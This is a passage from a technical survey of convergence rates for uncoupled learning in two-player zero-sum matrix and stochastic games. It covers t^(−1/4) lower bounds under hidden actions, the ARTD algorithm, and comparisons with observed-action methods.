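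Suppose player 2 had a third action at X, leading to a new state D where player 1 can win a lot if it plays well. Player 2 avoids D, so player 1 never learns to play there. Player 1's policy has a large duality gap, because player 2 could go to D and exploit it. Path convergence is unaffected, because play never passes through D and the definition assumes good play there.

The algorithm for this case is V-learning with its bonus and the entropy term, and the average gap shrinks like t^(−1/10). The underlying theorem shows that the gap exceeds a level u on at most order S²A³/(u⁹(1 − γ)¹⁶) steps, times the twentieth power of a logarithm. For u = 0.1 in the three-state game, this bound is 5 × 10¹⁵ steps, without the logarithmic factor. Despite this large bound, path convergence rules out endless cycling at the states that play keeps visiting. If the game restarts at random with probability 1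 − γ after each step, path convergence also implies that both players' average rewards approach the minimax value.

### Why convergence slows learning

The best possible rate was unknown in 2023. The only lower bound was of order t^(−1/2), which comes from ordinary bandits. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder Path*, prove that players who hide their actions from each other cannot reach it with their current policies, even in games with two actions each. Their games have the following form, where the entries are the probabilities that player 1 loses 1 unit:

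| | Player 2 plays 0 | Player 2 plays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays 0 | 2/3 − d | 1/3 + d |
| Player 1 plays 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Suppose d is either 0.05 or −0.05, and player 1 does not know which. In equilibrium, player 1 plays action 0 with probability 0.59 if d is 0.05 and 0.43 if d is −0.05. Player 2 randomises evenly in both cases, so both of player 1's actions lose exactly half the time, whatever d is. Once player 2 has reached its equilibrium strategy, player 1 can therefore learn nothing more about d.

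Before that, player 1 learns slowly. If player 2 plays 0 with probability 0.6, player 1's action 0 loses with probability 0.523 in one game and 0.543 in the other, so player 1 needs on the order of 600 tries to tell the games apart. If player 2 plays 0 with probability 0.51, the difference is a tenth as large, so player 1 needs 100 times as many tries.

When player 2 is a distance δ from even randomisation, one round gives player 1 information of order δ²d² about the sign of d. Player 1 can identify the sign only once this information totals about 1. If player 2 converged like t^(−1/2), the sum of δ² over T rounds would be only about log T, and player 1 would need a very long time to detect small values of d. The two players' errors balance when both shrink like t^(−1/4). The sum of δ² is then about 2√T, so player 1 can detect values of d down to order T^(−1/4).

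This bound is for the root mean square of the duality gap. The expected gap can be somewhat smaller, of order t^(−1/3), because the players may play far from equilibrium in a few rounds and close to it in the rest. If they play far from equilibrium in round t with probability t^(−1/3), these exploratory rounds add up to order T^(2/3), enough to detect a d of order T^(−1/3). The constants in the two bounds are small, 1/236 and 1/472, so the bounds are much more informative about rates than about the size of the gap in any particular run.

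Fiegel and colleagues also give algorithms that match these bounds. One uses the trick of rare exploration. Both players take a step of EXP3 in a share of rounds that falls like t^(−1/3), which is 1% after a million rounds, and in the other rounds they play the average policy that EXP3 has produced so far. They have to explore in the same rounds, so they share one random number at the start. Fiegel and colleagues concede that this is hard to justify in practice, because the rounds without exploration exist only to satisfy the definition of convergence and the players still have to compute averages.

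Their other algorithm pulls the policies strongly towards even randomisation and drops the implicit-exploration term that biases the loss estimates. The players don't need to share a number, but they must fix the number of rounds T in advance, and the bound is good only near the end. With two actions each, the bound on the root-mean-square gap reaches 0.1 after about 25 million rounds. Zhang reports that Fiegel and colleagues followed this in 2026 with an uncoupled method that achieves a rate of t^(−1/4) with high probability.

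Maiti, Zhang and colleagues (2026) obtain a similar rate with different feedback in *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems*. Players can choose points from any bounded convex set, such as a range of prices, and in each round they learn the exact payoff of the two chosen points. In a matrix game, this would mean seeing the average payoff of both players' mixes instead of the outcome of one random draw, so Maiti and colleagues warn against comparing their rate with those above.

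### Reaching the same rate with many states

In October 2026, Zhang extended the t^(−1/4) rate to discounted games with an algorithm called ARTD (adaptive regularised temporal-difference learning). In the method of Cai and colleagues, the stored state values both average noisy samples, which calls for quick updates, and define the matrix games that the policies are learning, which calls for slow ones. This conflict is worst for rarely visited states, whose matrix games can change many times between visits. ARTD uses two separate tables, w and z, for these two purposes, and changes the matrix games only after play has visited every state.

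After a step from s to s′ with reward r, each player forms the target Y = (1 − γ)r + γ w(s′), which lies between 0 and 1, and moves z(s) a little towards it. The player estimates the loss of the action it played by dividing w(s) − Y by the action's probability, with the sign reversed for player 2. It then updates its mix at s with a log-barrier penalty, −Σ log π(a). This penalty grows without limit as any action's probability approaches zero, so it keeps rare actions' probabilities away from zero more strongly than entropy does.

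The table w and the penalty weight τ stay fixed until play has visited every state at least once, a period that Zhang calls a cover. When a cover ends, each w(s) moves towards z(s) by at most a small multiple of τ, and τ falls by a small percentage. τ falls more slowly while z and w are far apart, which gives the values time to catch up. The states are public, so both players know when a cover ends, and they need neither a common clock nor a bound on L.

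Zhang's proof shows that the duality gap is at most of order (A + B)τ/(1 − γ)², up to logarithms. Getting τ down to a given level takes a number of covers proportional to τ^(−4), and each cover takes order L + 1 steps. With high probability, the gap after t steps is therefore at most of order

(A + B)(L + 1)^(1/4) / ((1 − γ)^(9/4) t^(1/4))

at every t simultaneously. The number of states appears only in logarithms and through L. The table compares this with other guarantees for the players' current policies when actions are hidden. Zhang derived the rate for phased OGDA from the bound on the distance to equilibrium.

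| Method | What the bound covers | Duality gap after t steps | Steps needed to halve the bound | Covers the three-state game? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phased OGDA (Wei and colleagues) | Final policies, with high probability | t^(−1/8) | 256 times as many | Yes |
| Best-response method of 2024 | Final policies, in expectation | t^(−1/8) | 256 times as many | No |
| Cai and colleagues | Policies at every step, with high probability | t^(−1/(9+ν)) | More than 512 times as many | Yes |
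| ARTD (Zhang) | Policies at every step, with high probability | t^(−1/4) | 16 times as many | Yes |

In the three-state game, the ARTD bound is about 33/t^(1/4), ignoring constants and logarithms, and falls to 0.1 after about 10¹⁰ steps. The bound for the method of Cai and colleagues takes about 10⁴⁷ steps to reach 0.1, even with the best choice of ν.

This comparison leaves out large constants. For γ = 1/2, τ starts at 256, and the penalty keeps every policy close to uniformly random until τ has fallen to about the size of the payoffs. How fast τ falls depends on a constant c, which the theorem only requires to be small enough. In the three-state game, τ needs more than 44,000 covers to fall from 256 to 1 with c = 0.1, and a thousand times as many with c = 0.01. Zhang reports no experiments, so a user would have to tune c and the starting value of τ by trial and error.

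ARTD also assumes more knowledge than decentralised Q-learning. Each player has to know that the game is zero-sum, how many actions the opponent has and which states exist. If the opponent does not follow the algorithm but their policy still converges, a player who runs ARTD approaches the value of a best response to the opponent's limiting policy.

A matrix game is a stochastic game with one state, so the lower bound of Fiegel and colleagues also applies here. ARTD's bound holds for every failure probability and grows only logarithmically as that probability shrinks, so it also bounds the root mean square of the gap. No algorithm can improve the exponent 1/4 for the root mean square unless the players get more information. The expected gap might still shrink as fast as t^(−1/3).

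When there are more than two players, or their interests are not opposed, results for a single stream need other structure. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* relies on the separate local states described earlier. Each player takes one gradient-type step per step of play and updates its estimate of its own transition probabilities only when a visit count reaches a power of two. Its average regret against any fixed stationary policy falls as T^(−1/2), so the record of play is an approximate CCE. The complexity depends on the local state spaces, so ten players with ten local states each contribute 100 local states instead of 10¹⁰ joint ones. The paper proves convergence of the current policies only under an additional stability condition, and gives no rate.

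### What hidden actions cost

In the two games of Fiegel and colleagues, a player 1 who sees player 2's actions can tell the games apart from the rounds in which both played 0. Player 1 loses 62% of these rounds if d is 0.05 and 72% if d is −0.05, so a few dozen of them are enough. This takes no longer if player 2 randomises evenly throughout. More generally, players who see each other's actions can estimate every entry of the payoff matrix with an error of order t^(−1/2) and play an equilibrium of the estimated game, provided they keep using every action often enough.

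*Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* achieves a t^(−1/2) rate, so making the gap ten times smaller takes about 100 times as many rounds. At the t^(−1/4) rate for hidden actions, it takes 10,000 times as many. Earlier hidden-action algorithms were slower still because of their design, but the difference between the exponents 1/4 and 1/2 comes from the missing information.

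This slowdown applies only when the players' current policies have to converge. With hidden actions, the average policy of two EXP3 players still approaches equilibrium at a rate of t^(−1/2), because they can keep exploring away from equilibrium throughout the run. Hiding the actions therefore doesn't worsen the exponent for a designer who trains in a simulator and needs a good matrix-game policy only at the end.

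The observed-action rate applies to matrix games. In a game with several states, a player who sees every action could also estimate the transition probabilities, but would need data on all AB joint actions in each state. The ARTD bound grows with A + B, so in games with many actions, a player who doesn't see the opponent's actions may have the better guarantee for a long time.
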